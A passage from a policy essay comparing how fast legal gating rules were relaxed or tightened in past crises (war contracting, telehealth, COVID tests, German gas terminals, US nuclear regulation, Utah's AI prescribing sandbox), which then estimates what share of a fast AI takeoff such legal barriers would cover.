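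The EU's sandboxes offer much less relief. A company develops and tests its system under the supervision of a national authority, which advises it on how to comply with the AI Act. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaches of the act, but it stays liable for any damage to others. It can later use the authority's report as evidence that its system complies. Every member state originally had to have a sandbox by August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus extended the deadline by a year. Spain started early and chose 12 projects in 2025.

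In October 2025, the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax specific rules for supervised tests in sectors such as health care, transport and professional services. Ministers ruled out changes to consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property. They also asked whether they should have a quicker way to make successful changes permanent and extend them from a pilot to general use. The lab would need new legislation to relax rules set by Parliament.

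### Numerical caps on self-driving vehicles

Federal vehicle safety standards assume a human driver, so a car without mirrors or a steering wheel may violate them. The transport secretary can exempt a manufacturer that shows its vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one, a power that long predates self-driving cars. The exemption usually lasts two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period.

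These decisions were slow despite the standing power to grant exemptions. Nuro, which made small delivery robots, applied in October 2018 and received the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle in February 2020. It never came near the cap and later stopped making its own delivery vehicles. General Motors applied in 2018 for a car without a steering wheel, withdrew the request in 2020, and applied again in 2022 for a different vehicle. It abandoned that vehicle in 2024 without having received a decision.

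In 2025 the safety regulator promised to decide on exemption requests within months. It also made American-made vehicles eligible for a separate exemption for demonstrations. Amazon's Zoox received a demonstration exemption that August and began offering free rides in Las Vegas the next month.

Only Congress can raise the 2,500 cap. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. A 2026 House bill would raise the cap to 90,000. Waymo had built a fleet of more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025 without this exemption, by keeping the steering wheels and pedals in its cars. Companies that can comply with an old rule at little cost may prefer to do so rather than use a waiver that limits sales.

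### Evidence from financial sandboxes

Financial regulators have the longest experience with sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known one in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 in 57 jurisdictions. The FCA mostly gives young companies a restricted license to test a product on a limited number of customers. It can waive its own rules but not acts of Parliament.

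Economists Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche studied the program's effect on funding in a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Companies entered the sandbox in successive groups, so they could compare changes in funding between companies that had entered and those that had not. Entry raised the amount of capital a company obtained by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about 50%. They attribute these increases partly to investors learning more about the companies and partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty.

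The comparison is better than a before-and-after count, but the FCA picks companies it considers innovative and ready to test, so investors might have backed them anyway. More funding also doesn't show that customers were better off. It mainly shows that a sandbox can make investors more confident about a company whose legal position was uncertain.

The FCA's own review of the first year reported 146 applications in the first two groups. The FCA accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. About 90% of the companies that finished testing in the first group continued toward a wider launch. A high rate is unsurprising, because the FCA had already turned down most applicants and companies that have paid to develop a product usually want to sell it.

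### Growth in an emergency

These programs could be larger than the number of admitted companies suggests. One AI company can serve a whole state, and Utah's law does not cap the number of patients. The office's director can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the two offices could end the advance review by physicians in a day. The vehicle exemption is less flexible because its cap is set by statute.

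Reviewing new applicants would be harder to speed up. Each application involves a 50-page proposal, several rounds of revision and a panel of outside clinicians, a process that suits five pilots better than 500. Officials could copy an existing agreement for similar products, or let any company that accepts standard terms join. The second option would turn the sandbox into a general rule change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European law, similarly describes sandboxes as time-limited tests of particular projects, not a way to authorize a technology on a large scale.

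State waivers also leave much of the law in force. Utah cannot waive the FDA's rules on medical devices, federal limits on controlled drugs or Medicare's payment rules, and its agreements have no force in Nevada. Its refill program depends partly on the FDA choosing not to intervene. A state could waive its own rules within days, but a hospital might still be unable to use the product or get paid for it.

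Liability could hold back companies even where officials have waived every rule. Utah's participants must have malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enroll a patient, and patients keep their right to sue. These terms are sensible for a small pilot, but in a pandemic an insurer might refuse to cover a system that had suddenly gone from hundreds of patients to millions. In March 2020 the FDA let manufacturers sell COVID-19 diagnostic tests before authorization, but few did, probably in part because they lacked protection from lawsuits. Makers of antibody tests were less cautious and put more than a hundred on the market without that protection. A government that wanted careful companies to deploy medical AI quickly might therefore have to offer them similar protection, which a sandbox agreement cannot provide.

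### Controlled learning or deregulation by exception

Supporters see a sandbox as a way to find out whether a rule is still useful before changing it for everyone. A legislature that waits for proof that AI can renew prescriptions safely may never get it if the law forbids anyone to try. Utah's pilot has already produced information that no laboratory test would have, such as how often physicians disagree with each other about a renewal. The state has also used what it learned to tighten Doctronic's terms. A small pilot is also easier to stop than a product that millions of people rely on.

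Critics see sandboxes and waivers as a way to remove rules without a public decision. Two companies with equally safe products can face different laws because only one has an agreement. This favors companies with the staff to write a long proposal and negotiate with officials. Utah's medical board, which had no say in the Doctronic agreement, now has a working group that meets with the AI office, but the board still cannot block a pilot.

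Utah's record so far looks more like learning than deregulation, mainly because physicians were still approving every renewal months after the state could have let them stop. The October expansion to starting patients on drugs is harder to defend as learning. Starting a drug requires a diagnosis, while renewing a prescription does not, and the published results on renewals all came from a phase when physicians checked every one. The SANDBOX Act would be closer to deregulation, since an agency that missed its deadline could lose its say over a waiver that might last ten years.

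## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. A dash means nobody can date when officials recognized the problem, so the decision lag includes the time they took to recognize it.

| Case | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Implementation lag | Legal route | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US war contracts, 1940 | Close to zero | 53 days | 2.5 to 3 years | Statute | Bidding returned in 1948 with 17 exceptions |
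| US war contracts, 1950 | About 6 months | Almost none | No clear figure | Emergency declaration | A narrower law on changing contracts is still in force |
| Medicare telehealth, 2020 | – | 46 days | Weeks | Statute, then waiver | Still loose, until the end of 2027 |
| Doctors' state licenses, 2020 | – | 1 to 2 months in most states | Months | Mostly governors' orders | Nearly all waivers gone by May 2023 |
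| Laboratory-designed COVID-19 tests | 11 days | 8 days | 10 weeks to reach 245 laboratories | Enforcement discretion | Looser still from August 2020, reversed in November 2021 |
| Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine | – | 21 days from application | About 4 months | Emergency declaration | Authorization ended in August 2025 |
| German gas terminals, 2022 | 3 days | 86 days | 199 days | Statute | Main exemptions ended in June 2025, but permits can run to 2043 |
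| Ukrainian drones | Most of 13 months | Under 3 months | 9 to 21 months | Cabinet resolution | Until martial law ends |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 139 days from companies' letter | 250 days | None, as the duties had not begun | Statute | Until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US test reactors, 2025 | No trigger event | No trigger event | 377 days | Transfer to another agency | Still in force |
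| Utah's AI prescriptions | No trigger event | About 1.5 years from the enabling law | Over 2 months | Waiver | 12 months, apparently extended |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 (a restriction) | – | 3 days from release | Under 7 hours | Letter under existing powers | 18 days |

Implementation lags vary the most, from hours to three years, depending mainly on how much people had to build. The table includes only gates that were relaxed, so it can't show how often gates relax under pressure.

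### Four explanations

When the power to relax a rule already exists, the decision takes less time, but the wait before someone uses the power is no shorter. The exception that let doctors prescribe controlled drugs by video had been in law for 12 years, yet officials took longer to use it than Congress and Medicare took to loosen telehealth payment. Congress passed the First War Powers Act in 11 days even though no such power existed. Existing powers seem to matter most when the legislature is divided or nobody wants to ask it to act, as with the test reactors and Anthropic's models.

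Such powers can also be easier to invoke than to end. Weitzman (2021) points out in *Back to Good* that a US president can declare a national emergency alone, but majorities in both houses of Congress cannot end it if the president vetoes their resolution. Donald Trump vetoed such a resolution after his 2019 declaration to fund a border wall.

The number of bodies that must agree affects the decision lag. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for an actor whose consent is necessary for a change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) places each player at a point on a map of possible policies and assumes that it prefers policies closer to that point. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the current policy. Adding players, or moving them further apart, tends to reduce the number of changes that can pass. But a player whose position lies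 between those of the others makes no difference, so counting institutions can overstate the obstacles.

The same model can explain why a crisis speeds up change. Suppose the House's ideal policy is at 4 on a line, the Senate's at 5 and the president's at 6, and the existing rule is at 5. The House would accept only a policy between 3 and 5, and the president only one between 5 and 7, so no change can pass. If a war then makes the existing rule as bad for all three as a policy at 0, all three would accept anything between 0 and 8, and many changes could pass.

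Posner and Vermeule (2004) discuss a similar idea from the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, that emergencies may matter because they change the constraints on decision-makers. Vermeule disputes a claim critics often make, that frightened legislators give the executive unlimited authority. The cases partly support him. Congress kept its ban on cost-plus-a-percentage contracts in 1941 and added oversight to the bank rescue in 2008.

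The number of veto players explains little about the speed of recognition. Ukraine's cabinet took 13 months even though it needed no vote in parliament. An executive route can also have more veto players than a legislative one. Tsebelis recounts that when French president François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government, its majority in parliament passed the same measures as laws, which he could not veto.

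Visible harm helps explain the recognition lag, but officials also have to see that the rule is causing the harm. Ukrainians knew their army lacked drones, but imports hid how much the rules were holding back domestic manufacturers. German ministers could see within days that their country had no gas terminal.

A loosened rule is more likely to last if the people who benefit from it can defend it. Medicare's many telehealth patients kept their waivers, while the scattered patients with a doctor in another state mostly lost theirs. A loosened rule is also more likely to last if it stays in force until someone repeals it, because a temporary waiver needs renewed support each time it expires.

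### Higgs's ratchet and loosened rules

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that crises leave governments permanently larger, because governments expand sharply in a war or depression and shrink only partway afterwards. He calls this a "ratchet effect." Wartime powers survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and people who have lived under an active government come to expect one. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. His *Government Growth* reports that US government spending rose from 7.5% of GDP in 1913 to 12.1% in 1920, and from 19.7% in 1937 to 27% in 1960.

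Sweden is a problem for Higgs's thesis. It stayed out of both world wars, yet its government spending reached 60.1% of GDP by 1980, well above the level in the countries in Higgs's table that had fought. In a discussion on Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that wartime had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend. Another participant read Higgs as claiming only that crises are a major trigger of government growth, not that growth requires them. That reading is fair, since Higgs also credits industrialization and changing ideas, but it makes the thesis harder to test.

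In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), Posner and Vermeule criticize the related view that courts must strictly enforce constitutional limits in an emergency. They ask what mechanism would keep emergency powers from shrinking again, and also consider a "libertarian ratchet" in the other direction.

The ratchet effect is weaker for loosened gating rules, which stayed partly loose in several cases but not all. Competitive bidding returned with exceptions, Germany kept its limits on lawsuits over gas terminals, and the new rule on prescribing controlled drugs is looser than the pre-2020 rule. But the privacy rules for telehealth returned in full, and the FDA ended its permissive policy on antibody tests after 49 days.

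The power to loosen a rule again seems to last longer than the loosening. Congress restored bidding after the Second World War but allowed a declared emergency to suspend it, as Truman's declaration did in 1950. This is only partly the reverse of what Higgs describes, because when a legislature lets an official waive a rule, companies may gain freedom, but the official also gains power over them.

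### US nuclear regulation in the 1970s

Nuclear power is the clearest counterexample. The United States made its nuclear rules stricter during an oil shortage, even though nuclear power could replace some of the oil.

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted and regulated reactors. A congressional committee and utilities short of power were pressing it to license plants faster, according to a short history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Then small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about the systems meant to prevent a meltdown. About 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the same break that had drained the simulated reactor, though the tests differed in many ways from a real plant. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, which damaged its credibility. It eventually held 135 days of public hearings on emergency cooling.

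That July, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to do its own environmental review of each reactor. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, finds that the AEC's reviews averaged 14 months for construction permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications under review at the time, and 33 months for later applications. Reviews had started to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling explains only part of the increase.

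In October 1973, Arab oil producers began an embargo against the United States. In *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, Nixon (1973) warned that petroleum supplies would fall at least 10% short of demand that winter. He asked the Atomic Energy Commission to cut the time needed to bring a nuclear plant into service from ten years to six. He asked Congress for authority to relax environmental rules temporarily, case by case, and for a reorganization of the energy agencies.

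The reorganization that created the NRC became law on October 11, 1974, 338 days after the speech (Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*). Nixon had wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) instead describes a commission that would "upgrade the regulation of nuclear power," separate from the agency that promoted it. The crisis had given Congress a reason to pass a bill, and critics of the AEC used it to strengthen safety regulation.

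Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, citing the analyst Charles Komanoff, reports that the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Some changes applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. Benson cautions that many early guides may have explained existing rules, in which case the count exaggerates the change.

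Utilities ordered 32 more reactors than they canceled in 1973, but in 1976 they canceled seven more than they ordered. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) concludes that changes won by opponents in the licensing process were the main cause of rising costs after 1970. But it also found that utilities postponed or canceled plants because of weak demand and financing problems. The AEC's list of causes for 1973 included late equipment, inflation and a shortage of skilled workers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*. Faster licensing alone would probably not have saved many of the canceled plants.

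The pattern repeated in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down during a second oil crisis. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 and added requirements on operator training and emergency planning. President Jimmy Carter wanted licensing to resume promptly, but only after the safety reforms, according to a 1980 congressional hearing.

Benson cites earlier research that attributes the intensity of the American dispute partly to the many points at which opponents could intervene, in contrast to Japan. Veto players protect whatever rule exists, so they alone can't explain why the rules tightened. Here a court and an agency could tighten the rules without a vote in Congress, and both chambers then had to agree to loosen them by statute. State governments could also slow a project without a veto. Benson finds that operating licenses took about 9% longer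 for each standard deviation of additional state participation.

The delays may have made reactors somewhat safer. Reactors whose operating licenses took 1% longer to review later reported about 0.4% fewer safety incidents, although Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the difference.

Nuclear power was also a poor remedy for an immediate oil shortage. Even a plant that met Nixon's six-year target would have produced nothing that winter, and reactors replace oil mainly where power plants burn it. At the 1980 hearing, the industry estimated that nuclear plants saved 548 million barrels of oil a year, while a critic put the figure between 67 million and 108 million.

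### Germany's last reactors

Germany is a close comparison because the same government loosened permits for gas terminals but kept its ban on nuclear power. Existing law required the last three reactors to close by the end of 2022. Energy prices were extremely high, and the opposition and one governing party wanted to keep the reactors running longer. The government extended the deadline only to April 15, 2023, when the reactors closed.

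Tsebelis counts each party whose votes a coalition government needs as a veto player. The Greens, whose roots are in the antinuclear movement, accepted the gas terminals and a short extension for the reactors but not a longer one. They argued that Germany mainly lacked gas for heating and industry, and that reactors could do little to replace it. They also had the advantage that the reactors would close unless parliament acted.

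Gating rules have also stayed in place under other kinds of pressure. The FDA kept its two-month safety requirement for COVID-19 vaccines despite objections from the White House, and the manufacturers supported a strict standard.

### When the activity is the remedy and when it is the threat

Officials tend to relax a gating rule when the activity it blocks seems likely to relieve the crisis, as with gas terminals, drones and video appointments. When the activity itself seems dangerous, the same urgency leads them to restrict it, as happened with reactors after Three Mile Island and with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

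Many activities can both cause harm and help prevent it. Reactors could save oil but could also melt down. Anthropic's models could help attackers find software flaws and help defenders repair them. The more visible danger has more influence on the rules. People can see when and where a reactor accident happened, but they can't see the oil that an unbuilt reactor would have saved. A shortage can have more influence than the activity's risks if people can see how the activity would end it, as with COVID-19 tests in February 2020.

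Restrictions can also take effect faster when a company only has to switch something off. The controls on Anthropic's models took effect overnight, but they soon ended. The NRC introduced its new requirements over several years, and those lasted.

### Wars, pandemics and economic rivalry

In a war or pandemic, people can count the dead, and most officials agree that they must act soon. In an economic rivalry, nobody knows when a country's lag will become permanent, or whether it will. Supporters of looser rules believe they face a deadline, while their opponents think there isn't one. In Tsebelis's terms, the players disagree about how bad the existing rule has become, so they also disagree about whether changing it is necessary or harmful.

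This disagreement makes a broad statute harder to pass and leaves more of the work to presidents and agencies. It may also explain why Colorado and the EU loosened their AI rules just before they were due to apply, since the laws' own start dates were the only deadlines both sides accepted.

A country can face urgent pressure to act even in peacetime. Congress loosened military purchasing rules in 1940, before the United States entered the war but soon after Germany conquered France. The AI race had produced no comparable event by mid-2025, and the Senate dropped the proposed moratorium on state AI laws even after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

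## How long legal barriers to AI would last in a fast takeoff or a race

Forecasters disagree about how long legal barriers to AI would last, partly because they expect takeoffs of different lengths. A rule that holds for a year matters a lot if AI becomes vastly superhuman within that year, and much less if the change takes a decade. Forecasters also have different rules in mind, and governments can approve a weapons contract much faster than a medical license.

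### Forecasts of the takeoff

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, describes one of the shortest takeoffs. In it, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and far surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task that December. The group thinks the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

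In the July 2026 podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for AI to fully automate AI research. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* uses 18 months as an example of the time from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* treats a takeoff by 2030 as one of three possibilities, alongside slowing progress and progress at the current rate.

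### The cost of keeping the rules

The argument that legal barriers would collapse quickly is that a country that kept them would soon be much poorer than its rivals and unable to match their armies. In interviews in 2023 and 2024, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that once AI and robots can do nearly all human work, including building more robots, an economy that allowed this could double in a year or less.

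Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are more cautious in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They find it plausible that AI able to replace most human labor would speed up growth about tenfold, because companies can add AI workers much faster than a population can grow. They consider nine objections and think most are unlikely to be decisive, but leave open how strongly governments would regulate AI.

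Compound growth explains the pressure. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be 3.2 times as large as the second after five years and about ten times as large after ten.

Much smaller differences in growth would still be expensive. RAND, a research organization, ran simulations in which an economy that embraced AI agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year than one that limited AI to tools. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, giving up one year of that extra growth would cost about $1.1 trillion in annual output. The simulations assume that developers have solved AI's safety problems, but many of the rules exist because those problems may not be solved. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) warns that competition between the United States and China may bring rapid deployment before either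 has a coherent policy.

AI has not yet produced growth on the scale that Shulman describes. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed daily life while American growth stayed at around 2% a year. This could prolong legal barriers, because officials may not believe they are giving up growth by abstaining from AI until another country has visibly pulled ahead.

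Even *AI 2027*, a fast-takeoff scenario, has governments relax legal barriers late. In the ending where the race continues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and governments waive "red tape." They do this because each country's AI has convinced its generals that the other side is building terrifying new weapons. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month.

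Ordinary rules last longer. The Pentagon's purchasing procedures slow its use of AI in late 2026, and new medicines are still waiting for FDA approval in 2028. The zones appear only after AI has surpassed humans at every cognitive task. Many legal barriers therefore last for the entire takeoff, even in this fast scenario, and collapse just afterwards.

### Why the rules might last

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, however quickly the models improve. Companies must first turn a new method into products, and people must then change how they work to use those products. Regulation slows this further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's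 behavior, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

The evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" suggests that adoption would be slow even without legal barriers. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing on real roads.

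The legal part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2025. The essay gives two examples of regulatory speed limits, the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's requirements for high-risk AI. The FDA has since let Utah's prescribing pilot go ahead, and the EU has postponed its requirements by 12 to 16 months. The practical part has held up better, because Utah's physicians were still checking the chatbot's refills months after the waiver.

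Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay doesn't cover the area where competitive pressure from an AI race would be strongest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It also argues that the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

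Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless humanity stops its development, also thinks regulation will hold back AI's economic effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he predicted that world output would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time," so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely help. Similarly, a company with an AI that could drive would still need official permission to put its cars on the road. He thinks such barriers will last until an AI is powerful enough to bypass them.

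Yudkowsky cited the FDA's "leisurely pace" during COVID-19 as evidence that governments don't respond to emergencies as worried outsiders expect. The vaccine record only partly supports him, because the trials took far longer than the FDA's three-week review.

His argument works because the law treats using AI and developing it differently. A company needs permission to let its AI prescribe drugs, but generally not to use it to help design the next one. Rules can therefore delay AI's visible benefits for years while research continues. They might slow research a little by reducing companies' revenue, but many profitable uses, such as writing software, need no license. The rules could also make officials complacent, because AI that has changed the economy little does not look like an emergency.

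### Holding gates shut by agreement

A government could also keep barriers or add new ones to slow a takeoff. On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the proposal "Plan A" and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the same scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the delay.

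The plan depends on a deal between the United States and China. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the best human experts.

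Plan A also has special economic zones, but they are meant to make AI-run industry easier to inspect. The participating countries would let total production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favorable review, quotes an estimate of about $200,000 for a permit to make one robot. Alexander explains that growth itself would need a limit because, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would be nine times as large after ten years. By restraining both countries, the deal would remove much of the disadvantage of abstaining that Shulman describes.

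Alexander thinks the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, because it could collapse if it went on longer. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips could also eventually support a dangerous secret project. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits. The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

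A domestic version would be easier to start. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with four options for the United States:

- a pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- a requirement to spend, for example, 70% of computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that companies publish;
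- a ban on using any model less than about nine months old for AI research;
- a limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It therefore thinks domestic pacing could gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

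Some policy researchers favor preparing to regulate AI over restricting it now. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, supports some preparation despite doubts about how much automated research would speed up AI. It warns that without preparation, a public backlash could produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. Such preparation would shorten the decision lag for closing a gate.

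### What a president could do alone

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose pacing today with little setup, although some of its proposals might need Congress. One commenter on the project's blog disagreed, arguing that no existing statute mentions training runs or limits on AI capabilities, and that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including the time to pass a law. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days and that officials had already restricted AI companies that year without a new law. Both are right, because a new regulatory system takes years but an order to one company can take effect the same day.

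The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president allocate scarce materials and facilities and require companies to fill defense orders first. A president could use it to send chips to a military AI project ahead of other customers. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans to use it to give other companies' data centers to the leading developer, which would raise that company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Citing the same act, one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks a worried government would simply take over the AI companies.

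The act also protects companies from damages for complying with an order, so it could weaken some liability rules. But it does not give a chatbot a medical license. It is an awkward basis for slowing AI, because Congress wrote it mainly to help the government get more of what it needs.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It is therefore better suited to imposing restrictions than to lifting them. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. A president could still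 try to use the act to cut off foreign customers from an American model, but using it to manage the domestic AI industry would be legally risky.

In a short takeoff, the timing of a court ruling matters as much as the result. Trump announced his broadest tariffs on April 2, 2025, 324 days before the Court ruled, and the government kept collecting them even after lower courts had found them unlawful. An unlawful AI order that lasted that long would cover 89% of a 12-month takeoff. But courts can act sooner, as when judges blocked President Biden's student debt plan before it canceled any debt.

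Presidents have more freedom over federal purchases and approvals, as the test reactors showed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that decades of accumulated veto points have made unilateral action tempting. The paper is about restrictions on AI, which it mostly opposes, but the same temptation applies to loosening rules, because a president in a hurry gains more by bypassing the ordinary procedure when it is slow.

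### Barriers no single official can waive

A president has little direct power over state rules. Every state licenses its own doctors and lawyers, and in the pandemic the waivers for doctors came state by state. The PREP Act, a 2005 law, is a partial exception for medical emergencies. It lets the health secretary protect suppliers of emergency medical products from lawsuits and override some conflicting state rules. The health department used it in 2020 to let pharmacists across the country give COVID-19 vaccines. A secretary might try to extend it to an AI that prescribes a pandemic drug, but not to one that treats back pain or gives legal advice.

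Liability is even harder to waive, because state courts develop much of the law case by case and juries often decide whether a company was careless. Congress could override these rules, but no official can suspend them. Insurers also decide for themselves which risks to cover.

In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Congress solved this with a law that made the federal government the defendant in injury claims. President Gerald Ford signed it on August 12, 141 days after he announced the program, even though he and Congress both wanted the vaccinations. The same delay would take up 39% of a 12-month AI takeoff.

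An AI might draft a good complaint in a minute, but a defendant in federal court normally has 21 days to answer it. Judges can shorten some deadlines, but the parties still have a right to a fair hearing and often to a jury. The rules on who may represent a client differ by state, and courts set most of them.

### An estimate of how much of a takeoff the rules would cover

Let *L* be the total legal lag, from the start of the takeoff to the legal act that opens the gate. It includes the recognition lag and the decision lag but not the time needed to build anything afterwards. If the takeoff lasts for a time *T*, the barrier binds for this share of it:

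share = *L* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

If legal barriers to AI took 13 months to loosen, as Ukraine's drone rules did, they would last through all of a 12-month takeoff, 72% of an 18-month one, 36% of a three-year one and 11% of a ten-year one. If they took six weeks, close to the time Medicare took to loosen its telehealth rules, they would last through about 12% of a 12-month takeoff.

The table applies the formula to three activities, with a quick and a slow case for each.

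| Activity and precedent | Lag | 12-month takeoff | 3-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing, if states act as they did in 2020 | 2 months | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| Prescribing, if a state follows Utah's ordinary process | 18 months | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| Test reactor, under the Energy Department | 377 days, including construction | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| Commercial reactor license, after new rules | 42 months | 100% | 100% | 35% |
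| Weapons procurement, as in the US in 1940 | 53 days | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Weapons procurement, as in Ukraine | 13 months | 100% | 36% | 11% |

The quick case for AI prescribing is optimistic, because the 2020 waivers covered only people who already had a license. The slow case covers one company in one state, so most patients would wait longer than it suggests. Without an emergency that AI doctors could relieve, the slow case seems closer to what would happen.

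The licensing lag for reactors would be 42 months if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 24 months to finish its new rules and then used all 18 months allowed for an application, though a company could apply sooner. Building a commercial plant would take years more, so in a takeoff of three years or less, faster licensing would produce little extra electricity unless AI also made construction much faster.

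Legal barriers to AI would probably relax first in weapons procurement. American agencies already have exceptions to competitive bidding for research and emergencies, and an AI race would give them an obvious reason to use those exceptions. Software also needs no new factory. An American purchase of AI therefore seems more likely to resemble the 53-day case than the Ukrainian one, although testing and integrating the system would take longer.

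Measuring a barrier by the share of the takeoff's time it lasts can exaggerate its effect, because the takeoff may speed up as it goes. Suppose AI capacity grows at a constant percentage rate and ends the takeoff 1,000 times as large as it began. After a fraction *f* of the time, capacity has made (1000^*f* − 1) / 999 of its total gain. A barrier that lasts for the first 36% of the takeoff covers only about 1% of the gain. It would have to last for 90% of the takeoff to cover half of the gain.

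Several gates can also block the same activity. Three gates that each take six months to open cause a total lag of six months if officials work on them at once, but 18 months if officials discover each gate only after opening the previous one.

AI could shorten the lag by drafting the rules. Federal rulemakings take a median of 401 days from the first public notice. Even if AI did all the writing and analysis instantly, an agency might still allow 30 days for comments and then have to wait another 30 before the rule took effect. The lag would fall to about 60 days, or 16% of a 12-month takeoff, if nobody sued and the White House approved the rule at once. But opponents could also use AI to submit thousands of detailed objections, which the agency would have to consider.

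Faster drafting would have helped Ukraine much less. Its decision lag was under three months, so eliminating that lag would still have left a recognition lag of at least ten months, or 83% of a 12-month takeoff. To save more time, AI would have to identify the rule causing the problem and convince officials of it.

Officials might also notice the takeoff late, especially if companies kept their best models for internal research. If they took six months to recognize it, about as long as Truman took to declare an emergency after North Korea invaded the South, a six-week procedure would end more than seven months into the takeoff. The barrier would then last for 62% of a 12-month takeoff instead of 12%.

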